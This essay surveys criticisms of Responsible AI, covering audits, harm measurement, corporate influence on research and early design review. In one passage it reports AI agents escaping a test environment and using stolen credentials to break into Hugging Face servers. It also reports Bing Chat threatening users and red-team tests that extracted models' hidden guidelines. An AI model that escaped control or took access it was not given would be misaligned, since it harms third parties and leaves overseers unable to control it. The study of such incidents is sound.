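# Criticisms of Responsible AI and whether harm-reduction design can answer them

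## What Responsible AI is and what its defenders claim for it

Responsible AI (RAI) is research and practice that aims to make the design, deployment and governance of artificial intelligence ethical, safe and beneficial to society. Its practitioners work in technology companies, universities, standards bodies, charities and governments. Their work ranges from testing whether face-analysis software works as well on dark skin as on light to drafting rules on what a chatbot should decline to do. Much of their recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

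Critics of Responsible AI (RAI) object that companies steer it, that it repairs systems after the damage is done, that it covers too little, that it makes products over-cautious, or that it draws attention away from who holds power over AI. One group of replies proposes changing which ideas developers pursue, how they train models, and how chatbots behave. Both the objections and the replies depend on what RAI is and what it has achieved so far.

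### Where the label came from

Philosophers were writing about "computer ethics" by the late 1970s. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) dates the name "Responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began using it for programmes meant to bring AI products into line with public expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Academics already used the term "AI ethics", and an expert group advising the European Commission chose "trustworthy AI" in 2019. The three terms soon came to overlap in meaning.

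Tollon and Vallor suspect that firms had a reason to prefer "responsible" to "ethical". Ethics raises open questions about justice and the good life, which a company may not want to ask. Responsibility can be treated as the less demanding matter of following the right process with the right checklist. This led to early suspicions of ethics washing, meaning ethical statements or programmes that improve a company's image without changing its conduct. The suspicions had some basis. Organisations had published more than 80 sets of guidelines by 2019, yet in a count that Tollon and Vallor cite, only half of 24 large technology firms with guidelines had taken any concrete step to implement them.

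The commercial race that followed the arrival of LLM products in 2022 weakened even the stated commitments. Google DeepMind, Meta, Twitter/X and Microsoft broke up Responsible AI teams, though Microsoft kept an Office of Responsible AI. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons, and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed unfair bias from its remit.

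### Principles and scope

The companies' lists of principles are very similar. Microsoft lists six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google lists "interpretability" instead of transparency, meaning that people can understand why a model produced an output, and Meta adds robustness and user control. A system that met all these principles would work about equally well for different groups of people, fail rarely, protect personal data and let outsiders find out how it works, and an identifiable person or organisation would answer for the results.

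Researchers use the same words for Responsible AI (RAI) but disagree about what it involves. *Responsible AI* (Vassilakopoulou, Parmiggiani and colleagues, 2022) traces three lines of research to three disciplines. Computer scientists treat RAI as a set of requirements that a system must verifiably meet. Specialists in human-computer interaction treat it as a way of designing systems that extend human abilities and leave people in control. Philosophers ask whether a given use is legitimate at all. A product could satisfy one of these groups and fail the other two. If a welfare office wants software to flag suspicious claims, for example, the computer scientist checks whether its errors fall more heavily on one group, the designer checks whether a caseworker can overrule it, and the philosopher may ask why the office is automating this judgment at all.

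Vassilakopoulou and colleagues define RAI as a practice of developing, using and governing AI. In their account, people remain responsible throughout, and it is a common misreading of the name to think that the machine itself takes on responsibility. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) uses RAI more broadly, for all work on responsible, ethical or trustworthy computing. This broader definition includes AI safety, but researchers disagree about whether safety is part of RAI. Microsoft's researchers count a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) as an RAI matter, while many researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI see themselves as a separate field.

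### Kinds of harm

A principle such as fairness gives an engineer little to test for, so researchers have tried to fill that gap with lists of harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) provides the most comprehensive list. "Sociotechnical" means treating a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it, and "harms" here means the adverse experiences people have once a system is in use. The team gathered 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing research, labelled every harm described in them, and grouped the labels into five kinds.

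| Kind of harm | What goes wrong | An LLM example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Output repeats unjust beliefs about a social group, or leaves the group out | A model refers to women doctors as if "doctor" alone meant a man |
| Allocative | A group loses opportunities, resources or income | A model trades on an artist's ideas without breaching copyright, and the artist earns less |
| Quality-of-service | The product works worse for some people because of who they are | A chatbot misreads questions in a regional dialect, so its speakers must rephrase them |
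| Interpersonal | Relations between people suffer, or a person loses control, health or privacy | A harasser has a chatbot write a stream of messages to a former partner |
| Societal | Damage builds up in public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Generated falsehoods spread until readers cannot tell what to trust |

The doctor and artist examples come from the literature that Shelby and colleagues reviewed. The dialect and harassment examples apply that literature's findings about voice assistants and connected devices to chatbots.

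The categories are uneven. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms were each based on 10 to 14 codes, on which researchers largely agreed. Interpersonal harms drew on 66 codes and societal harms on 68, so the interpersonal category includes problems as different as stalking, lost privacy and collisions with machines. A chatbot that deepens a user's distress would also fall there, in the least settled part of the scheme. Shelby and colleagues finished charting their sources in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. They concede that these sources lean towards Western views, that any list can draw attention away from harms it omits, and that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms.

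### The main tools

Documentation is the simplest of the tools. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that lists its intended uses, the tests its developers ran and the results for different groups. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) shows why customers need this information. The study examined three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. None of the vendors' documentation gave results on existing tests of that task, so customers had no way of knowing for whom the products failed.

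A fairness toolkit is a software library for finding such failures. The developer supplies the system's outputs, the correct answers and a label for each person's group, and the software calculates each group's error rate and the gap between them. One study of speech recognition found that systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. On a test with equal amounts of speech from each group, the average would be 27%, which matches neither group's rate. The developer can then add training data or adjust the system, and measure again. The method needs group labels and agreed correct answers, and many applications have neither.

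In an impact assessment, developers or researchers write down whom a system might harm, and how, while they can still change it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced similar statements for research papers and later turned them into a checklist. Olteanu and colleagues show that a good statement would also cover less obvious harms. For a study that pays crowd workers to label hateful text, it would address both the effects on those workers and the possibility that publishing the study could encourage others to use the same method. They also point out, with some embarrassment, that conferences devoted to Responsible AI did not require such statements, and they warn of a "checkbox culture" in which people fill in the form and think no further.

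An audit is a systematic test of a finished system. Outside auditors often have no access to the code, so they give the product chosen inputs, as a customer would, and compare the outputs. Doing this by hand is slow, and an LLM can produce an unlimited variety of text, so the industry has turned to automated harm measurement. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues describe the version they built at Microsoft in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (2023).

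Their system sets one LLM to test another. Experts on a particular harm write templates for imaginary users. In one sample, "John" is searching the web with a chatbot, mentions something he has read about a topic and asks for more; the software fills in the topic. An LLM plays John and converses with the model under test. A further LLM call, to OpenAI's GPT-4 in these experiments, then grades each conversation against written guidelines, for instance on a scale of severity from 1 to 10. The experts also decide where a defect begins, say at 7. The result is a single number:

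defect rate = conversations graded as defects ÷ all conversations

The defect rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, so 30 out of 200 gives a rate of 15%. In a trial on three models, whose names the team withheld, the defect rate for reproducing protected song lyrics was 45.8% for one model and 17.9% for each of the other two. The rates for violent content ranged from 17.1% to 17.7%, too close to tell the models apart.

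The results depend on how accurately the grader, GPT-4, scores answers. To check this, Magooda and colleagues had people and GPT-4 score the same 266 answers from 1 to 5 on whether each followed from the documents supplied with the question. The scores matched exactly in 60% of cases and came within one point of each other in 80.5%, though two graders picking scores evenly at random would come within a point 52% of the time. The team did not yet know how often two people would agree. They acknowledge that a defect rate of zero shows only that the model passed the tests in that set, and that the method is best used to compare one model or one remedy with another. GPT-4 is long out of date, but even with a better grader, the results would still depend on how the experts define the harm.

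### Where an LLM product can change

Measurement helps only if someone can act on the result, and the people building an LLM product can do so at several points. Suppose a housing charity plans a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about eviction.

The charity first decides what to use AI for. While the plan is still an AI concept, an early idea for a specific use before any system exists, the charity can drop it or narrow it to a tool that finds the right form and leaves advice to staff. The next stage is the training data, the text the underlying model learned from. The model's developer can filter or add to this text, but the charity usually cannot because it rents the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or on people's ratings of answers, affects how readily the model refuses requests, how often its answers express uncertainty, and whether they flatter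 the user.

System instructions are text that the product places ahead of every conversation. The assistant in the Microsoft grading exercise had instructions to answer only from the supplied documents and to cite them. Such instructions are easy to add and take effect at once, but they are weak protection by themselves. When Magooda and colleagues tried to make their three models reveal hidden guidelines, between 51.5% and 79.4% of the attempts succeeded.

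The interface is everything the tenant sees. The charity could show the source document beside each answer, put a button for reaching a human adviser at the top of the screen, or remove features that make the software seem human. Monitoring begins after release, when staff read samples of conversations, follow up complaints and add filters. Corrections made at this stage are post-hoc fixes, and much of the criticism of RAI is that it consists mostly of them.

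Different organisations control these points of intervention. The model's developer controls the training data and most of the fine-tuning, while the charity controls the chatbot's use, instructions and interface. A member of the public who complains about the chatbot may therefore reach an organisation that can fix only part of the problem.

Harm-reduction design here means any change made at any of these places to lower harm. Shelby and colleagues also use "harm reduction" in this broad sense. Public-health workers use it more narrowly, to mean making a risky activity safer for people who will do it anyway instead of demanding that they stop, as when a clinic hands out clean syringes. The two senses can recommend opposite things. If someone who has already decided to take a drug asks a chatbot how to avoid an overdose, a refusal might count as harm reduction in the broad sense, because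 the chatbot's designers hoped to prevent harm, but it would be a failure in the public-health sense.

### The case for gradual repair

Defenders of RAI need only claim that a defect tends to shrink once someone has measured it and published the result with the maker's name attached, not that these tools make a system harmless. A published error rate gives engineers a target, lets customers compare products, and embarrasses companies that do nothing. Companies have already sold these systems, and people live with the errors now. Measuring and publishing those errors doesn't have to wait until people agree on who should control AI.

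The best evidence for the proposition comes from two audits of face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018. The products they tested are long gone, but few other cases have measurements from both before and after publicity.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of photographs that researchers used to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could score well while failing on dark skin. They then assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had a high share of women. A dermatologist assigned the skin types. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

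The three systems' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but their error rates varied widely by skin type and gender. No system's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. MIT News reported that two of the systems erred more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, close to the rate expected from guessing. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper, Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether picture quality explained the gap. They looked at the South African photographs alone, where quality was consistent and skin types varied, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

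The three companies received the findings privately in December 2017, and the press named the companies in February 2018. That August, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then, all three original companies had released new versions.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
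|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% |

The repair did not make the software less accurate for other people. Overall error at the three named companies fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and lighter-skinned men did no worse than before. IBM's case also shows why outsiders should do the measuring. The company reported a new error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors found, because it counted only the guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence.

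It is unclear whether publicity caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, so nobody can say whether those two had been improving at the same pace. The companies in the original audit were also large and prominent, and might have responded to other pressures. But Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and a later study found a similar pattern. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests from October 2019 of Microsoft, Amazon and a newcomer, Clarifai, on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon had been publicly named by then and had released a new version, and its accuracy on gender differed by 0.5 percentage points between its best-served and worst-served groups. At Clarifai, which no one had audited, the gap was 19.1 points. Amazon's gap in the earlier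 tests was about 31 points. Those tests used different photographs, so the Amazon figures are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to attribute such a large fall to the choice of photographs.

The same study also contains the best reason for caution. The products estimated age as well as gender, and the earlier audits had not tested age. The gap between groups in age estimation was 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon, and darker-skinned women again got the worst results. The companies had fixed what the auditors tested and apparently little else. Raji and colleagues also worry that audits can make harmful software seem acceptable, since software that sorts every face into male or female can hurt transgender and non-binary people even when it scores perfectly. The effort to collect more varied faces caused harm too, when IBM built a dataset from photographs on the image-sharing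 site Flickr of people who had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition collection. Lawmakers were proposing to use such audits to certify the technology, but Raji and colleagues, who include the original auditors, advised against treating a good score as proof of safety.

Publicity can therefore get a defect fixed quickly if the defect is defined narrowly enough to count. It is unclear how far this applies to LLMs. A gender classifier has two possible outputs, and every portrait came with a reference label, so a single percentage could embarrass a vendor in February and show its progress in August. Most of a chatbot's answers have no such label, so graders must judge them one at a time. Each face-analysis vendor also controlled its whole product and could replace the faulty part, while the charity with its rented chatbot could not. Still, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered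 Agents* (2026), which cites Raji and Buolamwini, examines software that uses an LLM to carry out tasks. Even the face-analysis audits counted only photographs of politicians and celebrities that the software misclassified, and did not follow anyone whom the police or an employer had judged with its help, before or after the repair.

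## The charge that companies set the research agenda

Critics say AI research suffers from corporate capture, meaning that the companies under study shape the questions, funding or findings of the research about them. These companies hold the data, employ many of the field's researchers, fund others, and sponsor the conferences where both groups present their work. Outside researchers could expose faults in face-analysis products without the vendors' permission, because anyone can buy such a product and run photographs through it, but much else about AI is harder to study from outside.

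The charge combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that companies do little RAI research relative to how much AI they build. The second is that they influence what everyone else studies. The third and harshest is that their ethics programmes are ethics washing and don't change their conduct. The first two claims can both be true, because influence depends on which papers people read and who funds the next ones, so a company that publishes little can still steer the field.

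### How much companies publish

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) is the largest count of corporate RAI research. The team collected 679,919 peer-reviewed papers published from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent. For comparison, it collected 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading universities over the same years. Many of these papers have nothing to do with AI, so the team had to identify the RAI papers among them.

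Keyword searches pick up too much. A search for "fairness" returns a paper on sharing capacity in WiFi networks. Ahmed and colleagues instead trained software on 7,355 example papers, of which 930 were RAI papers, and used the three leading RAI conferences as their model of the field. One program read each paper's abstract. Another looked at the title and the name of the journal or conference. Each gave a score for how likely the paper was to be RAI, and the team combined the two:

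combined score = 0.7 × abstract score + 0.3 × title-and-venue score

A paper counted as RAI if its combined score passed 0.5. A paper with an abstract score of 0.6 and a title-and-venue score of 0.2 would just miss, with a combined score of 0.48. When the team checked 500 of the results by hand, the software had sorted 92.4% correctly. But RAI papers are rare, so software can have high overall accuracy while missing many of them. The gap between companies and universities is more credible because the team found the same gap when it sorted the papers again with an expert list of keywords and with an LLM.

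Of the 519 firms that published any AI research, 34.5% published at least one RAI paper in those thirteen years. The team also compared the 100 firms with the most AI papers to the 100 universities. On average, RAI made up a smaller share of the firms' AI research, even when highly cited papers were given more weight. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities.

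The pattern is similar in conference papers. Between 2018 and 2022, companies co-authored a steady 20% to 23% of papers at the three RAI conferences, while their share at ten leading general AI conferences rose from 29% to 37%.

Company papers also covered fewer topics. Ahmed and colleagues used software to group the abstracts of 391 RAI papers written only by company authors and 10,408 written only by university authors into ten themes, based on their vocabulary. Company papers focused on bias, explainability, algorithmic fairness and how people interact with AI. University papers paid more attention to moral questions and equity, and mentioned human rights and the environment more often. Because a small sample tends to cover fewer topics by chance, the team repeated the comparison with a random 400 university papers and got consistent results. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority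 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes a corporate preference for work done before release, such as testing and model alignment. However, it counts bias among the neglected topics, whereas Ahmed and colleagues found that companies concentrated on it.

These counts are good evidence that most AI firms published little RAI research before 2023, but much weaker evidence about what those firms did in private. A company can study a product's harms at length and publish nothing, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. The data also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they miss the period in which LLM companies grew large. The counts exclude some of those companies' best-known safety research because it came out on their own websites without peer review. The choice of training examples probably affected the counts too, since software trained on papers from fairness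 and accountability conferences may miss a technical paper on making a model safer.

### Whether the research reaches products

Patents cite the earlier work they draw on, so Ahmed and colleagues used these citations to examine whether RAI research is used in commercial inventions. They matched the papers in their sample against 32.7 million citations from American patents to scientific papers. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

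| Patents searched | Who wrote the papers | RAI papers cited | Conventional AI papers cited | RAI papers per 100 conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patents | Companies | 88 | 7,532 | 1.2 |
| All patents | Universities | 396 | 15,236 | 2.6 |
| AI patents only | Companies | 3 | 1,438 | 0.2 |
| AI patents only | Universities | 17 | 1,949 | 0.9 |

The raw counts look worse than they are because there are far fewer RAI papers than conventional ones to cite. Ahmed and colleagues' plot of institutions' output has a reference line at 2.5 RAI papers for every 100 conventional ones. If universities publish at about that rate, patents in general cite academic RAI papers roughly as often as one would expect. The figures for AI patents are lower, but that collection ends in 2018, when there was very little RAI literature for inventors to cite. The study's earliest papers from the RAI conferences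 date from that year.

Patents are also a poor measure of this kind of work. IBM gave away its fairness toolkit, which contains more than 70 measures and repair methods, and a decision to cancel a harmful product leaves no patent. Ahmed and colleagues mention the toolkit, along with ethics offices and certification schemes at other firms, as ways of applying RAI research that do not appear in patents. The patent data is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore RAI research.

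### A small share with a large influence

The same study also offers evidence of influence. Ahmed and colleagues looked at the 50 most-cited papers from the three RAI conferences and found that half had company authors, including six that had only company authors. Google appeared on ten papers and Microsoft on nine. By comparison, about a fifth of all papers at these conferences had company authors. Students who enter the field through its most-cited papers will therefore often read work that companies helped produce, even though most AI companies have never published on the subject.

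Citations can reflect quality, and a company that publishes only its best work will look more influential than one that publishes everything. Funding is a more direct way to affect what people study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) draws on the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

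The link between funding and citations is weaker than those medians suggest. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and interpret this as funding explaining 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%. They also found that company-funded papers disproportionately cite other company-funded papers, but that this pattern is even stronger within the publicly funded and unfunded groups.

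Company involvement in research appears higher when measured by authorship than by funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing, the field that produced LLMs. At least one author worked for a company on 27.65% of them, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of all the papers had company authors alone, so most papers with a company author were collaborations. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest and do not test whether it affected the findings. Under their definition, Buolamwini and Gebru's face-analysis audit also had a conflict, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when it came out, yet the audit publicly embarrassed Microsoft.

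These surveys cover AI research in general. For ethics research, Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier count in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. Conference sponsorship is harder to assess. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) reports that earlier research on the effects of sponsorship came mainly from medicine and public health, and that few people have studied the wider pattern in any field.

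### The Pymetrics audit

Counts of authors and funders cannot show how a conflict of interest affects a piece of research. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) closely examines one case, an audit of software from the company Pymetrics. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the leading meeting for RAI research, published the audit in 2021.

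Pymetrics sells a tool for screening job applicants. Applicants complete tasks that resemble IQ-test questions, and a model scores how closely their answers match those of employees the hiring firm considers successful. American guidelines treat a selection method as suspect if any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should. Researchers at Northeastern University tested the software and found that it met this standard.

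Pymetrics had paid for the audit, opened its source code to the auditors and set the criteria they would apply. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and one of the academic authors sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics then described the product as "independently audited" in its marketing.

Young and colleagues object to the questions that the audit's terms ruled out. Those questions matter because a tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still reward applicants for resembling a firm's current staff. Young and colleagues do not show that the result was wrong, and they accept that an audit on other terms might have reached the same conclusion. The auditors had also disclosed the money and the limits in their published paper. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper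 had the software failed. Readers cannot check this guess, because they would not know about a failed audit that nobody published.

The FAccT conference had close ties to the industry. Its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable foundations, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms. Young and colleagues want a public register of research funding across computing, far more places for activists and the people AI harms, and open debates in the main programme. They also worry that critics who publish at FAccT lend it their authority. By 2022 the conference had introduced more detailed disclosure rules, under which Young and colleagues declared a Microsoft internship and a social relationship with the founder of one of Pymetrics's competitors. Their disclosures suggest that few people in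 the field have no ties to industry.

### How honest research can still mislead

Medicine has more experience with this problem. Young and colleagues point to reviews of clinical trials in which company sponsorship is associated with results that favour the sponsor, even when the methods are sound. The bias enters through what researchers choose to test, how they interpret the results and which results they publish.

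*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology research has the same weakness. One mechanism it describes is "industrial selection". Suppose ten scientists study why falsehoods spread online. Five suspect careless users and five suspect the platform's design. A platform funds the first five and never interferes with their work. They can afford larger studies, which bring them better jobs, more students and seats on editorial boards. After ten years the field mostly studies careless users, even though no one has faked a result or changed their mind.

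Choices within a study can have a similar effect. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as large if there were no real effect, and treat a low value as evidence that the effect is real. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers accepted any value below 0.1 when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. In a joint project with academics on the 2020 American election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of tests raised the value to 0.076, and the team counted the result as no effect. It would have counted as an effect under the threshold Meta had used for benefits. The correction is good practice, though, and the comparison would be fairer if both studies had made it. Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' examples come from social media,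 so they are better evidence of how AI companies could influence research than of how they have.

Readers could allow for such ties if they knew about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's public list of researchers it had funded, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Because this compares people with papers, the gap is only suggestive evidence of undisclosed funding.

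AI policy provides a clearer case. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses an article in which seventeen researchers argued that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not mention that five of them held positions at companies, including a vice-presidency at Meta. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The argument may be sound, but a legislator deciding how much weight to give it would want to know about the company positions.

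### Design methods that suit the seller

Another version of the charge applies to researchers whether or not companies fund them. In value sensitive design, a well-known method for bringing ethics into engineering, designers identify the people a system will affect, find out what those people care about and turn the answers into product requirements. Critics object that this takes the product as given. They say it converts a dispute about justice into a list of features, which technology companies know how to build and sell. On this view, researchers serve the industry's business model whenever they try to fix the problems its products cause.

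For the housing charity's eviction chatbot, a designer using the method would interview tenants and might propose plainer wording, a privacy notice and a quicker route to a human adviser. The critics would start with a tenants' association and ask why so many people face eviction, and whether software would help them at all. Their model is an older Scandinavian tradition in which computer scientists worked with local trade unions on how new systems would change members' jobs, and also tried to influence labour agreements.

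This criticism fairly describes what the method leaves out, but it is weak evidence of corporate influence because it gives no cases of researchers who dropped a political question to please a funder. The topic counts from Ahmed and colleagues are also evidence against the strongest version of the charge. If the industry's framing of problems had taken over, we would expect university papers to look like company papers, but they still give much more space to moral and social questions. Tenants may also want the better chatbot while they campaign for fewer evictions.

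### Why not keep companies out?

Defenders of company research answer that some studies are impossible without it. In 2024 industry produced 90% of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Some faults, such as abusive language, may become visible only in very large models, which few universities can afford to train. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see what millions of people ask it and how it replies. In return for their compromises, the Pymetrics auditors could read source code that the company normally keeps secret.

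Many critics accept that companies have resources universities lack. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation of universities from industry because researchers would lose data they cannot get elsewhere. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study, experts doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research but recognised that companies have unmatched data and skilled staff. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, funded student fellowships at universities so that studies of people would go through university ethics review.

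But companies are the only ones with access partly because they refuse it to others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a current project in which Meta gives four outside teams data about teenage users but does not allow them to study which posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers have studied this, and found that material close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what appeared in the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, against 3.3% for others. Even careful outside teams cannot find a harm like this without data on which posts teenagers saw.

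Researchers' need for access to company data is a good reason to let companies take part in research, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the questions or decide which results are published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would have journals require independent ethics review for company studies, enforce disclosure, and consider registering studies in advance so that outsiders can count the ones that are never published. Companies would keep their data but would find it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

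### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the most serious of the three claims and the hardest to test, because outsiders can usually see only a company's public image. Sincere and insincere companies alike will publish principles, open an ethics office and seek a certificate. Outsiders could tell them apart by decisions that cost money, such as delaying a launch or abandoning a product, but companies seldom explain those decisions in public.

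The limited evidence points both ways. Ahmed and colleagues cite interviews as evidence that employees who raised ethical concerns met obstacles because their firms put product launches first. They also cite their own related work, which suggests that companies' RAI papers may improve the companies' standing with regulators and the public more than their products. However, the face-analysis vendors did repair the faults that auditors had measured, though only after outsiders had named them.

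Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat fits neither description. The search assistant, released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues report that Microsoft patched the fault but never published an account of its cause. This was not ethics washing, because the company changed its product, but it withheld knowledge that would have helped other developers avoid the same mistake. Judging "the industry" as a whole would hide such differences. The gap between IBM or Google and the two-thirds of AI firms with no RAI papers is another reason to judge companies individually.

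### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised the question of what happens when a company's own researchers deal with outsiders. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives as background an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

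OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced AI can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

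The public facts fit either account. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and may also enforce confidentiality most strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. OpenAI invited METR in and METR published, which counts against simple suppression. The dispute is also about what employees may tell an outside evaluator, not which subjects a company funds. One case cannot show how often such things happen, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

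The case does show how much depends on records that the employer holds. An outsider choosing between the two accounts would need to see the messages to METR, the wording of the policy, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology researchers to climate scientists in a world where only oil companies had the climate data.

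## The charge that it acts too late, and methods for judging an idea before it is built

Even research free of company influence can come too late to help. Fairness toolkits, audits and documentation mostly require an existing model, and by then an organisation has chosen a problem, collected data and spent money. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (*AI Mismatches*, 2025) argue that most RAI tools don't address those earlier choices, and that some AI concepts are bound to fail however well engineers build them. They want developers to judge ideas before building them, and to change or drop the bad ones.

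Some tools exist for the early stages. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) sorts responsible AI tools across nine stages, from a product's value proposition to its monitoring after release. But its example for organisations that deploy AI and are still formulating the problem is a software toolkit for reducing bias in models, which is little use to someone deciding whether to build a model at all.

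### When the fault lies in the problem

*Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) takes the designer Bill Buxton's distinction between "making the right thing" and "making the thing right" and applies it to AI. A team makes the right thing by sketching many ideas and choosing well among them, then makes the thing right by improving the idea it chose. The face-analysis vendors were making the thing right when they cut their errors on darker-skinned women, but this didn't settle whether software should be sorting every face into male or female.

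Sometimes the unfairness follows from the prediction itself. Suppose a bank wants software to flag loan applicants who will default. In group A, 40 of 100 applicants would default, compared with 10 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the software catches 80% of future defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
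| Group A | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| Group B | 8 | 9 | 47% |

The error rates are equal, yet most flagged applicants from group B are good borrowers. The bank could adjust the software to make flags equally reliable for both groups, but then the error rates would differ. No imperfect model can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its flags when the groups default at different rates. Saxena and colleagues make the broader claim that fair prediction is impossible in such cases. Either way, the bank has to decide which unfairness it can defend, or whether to make the prediction at all, and a fairness toolkit can't settle that.

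Late repairs can also make bias worse. A de-biasing method usually relies on existing data both to correct the model and to check the correction. If police have searched one district far more often than another, arrest records will show more crime there, and a method that relies on those records can appear to succeed while the model keeps sending officers to the same streets. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier studies in which de-biasing amplified the bias when the data were bad enough, though they did not test this themselves. Late repairs can still work, as the face-analysis repairs did on a task where auditors had a reference label for every photograph.

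Developers can sometimes change the problem late in the process. Some image-recognition systems labelled women doctors as nurses. One remedy Saxena and colleagues mention is to replace both labels with "medical professionals", which a developer could do after release. The labels would be less specific, but the system would no longer make that mistake.

### How AI Mismatches judges an idea

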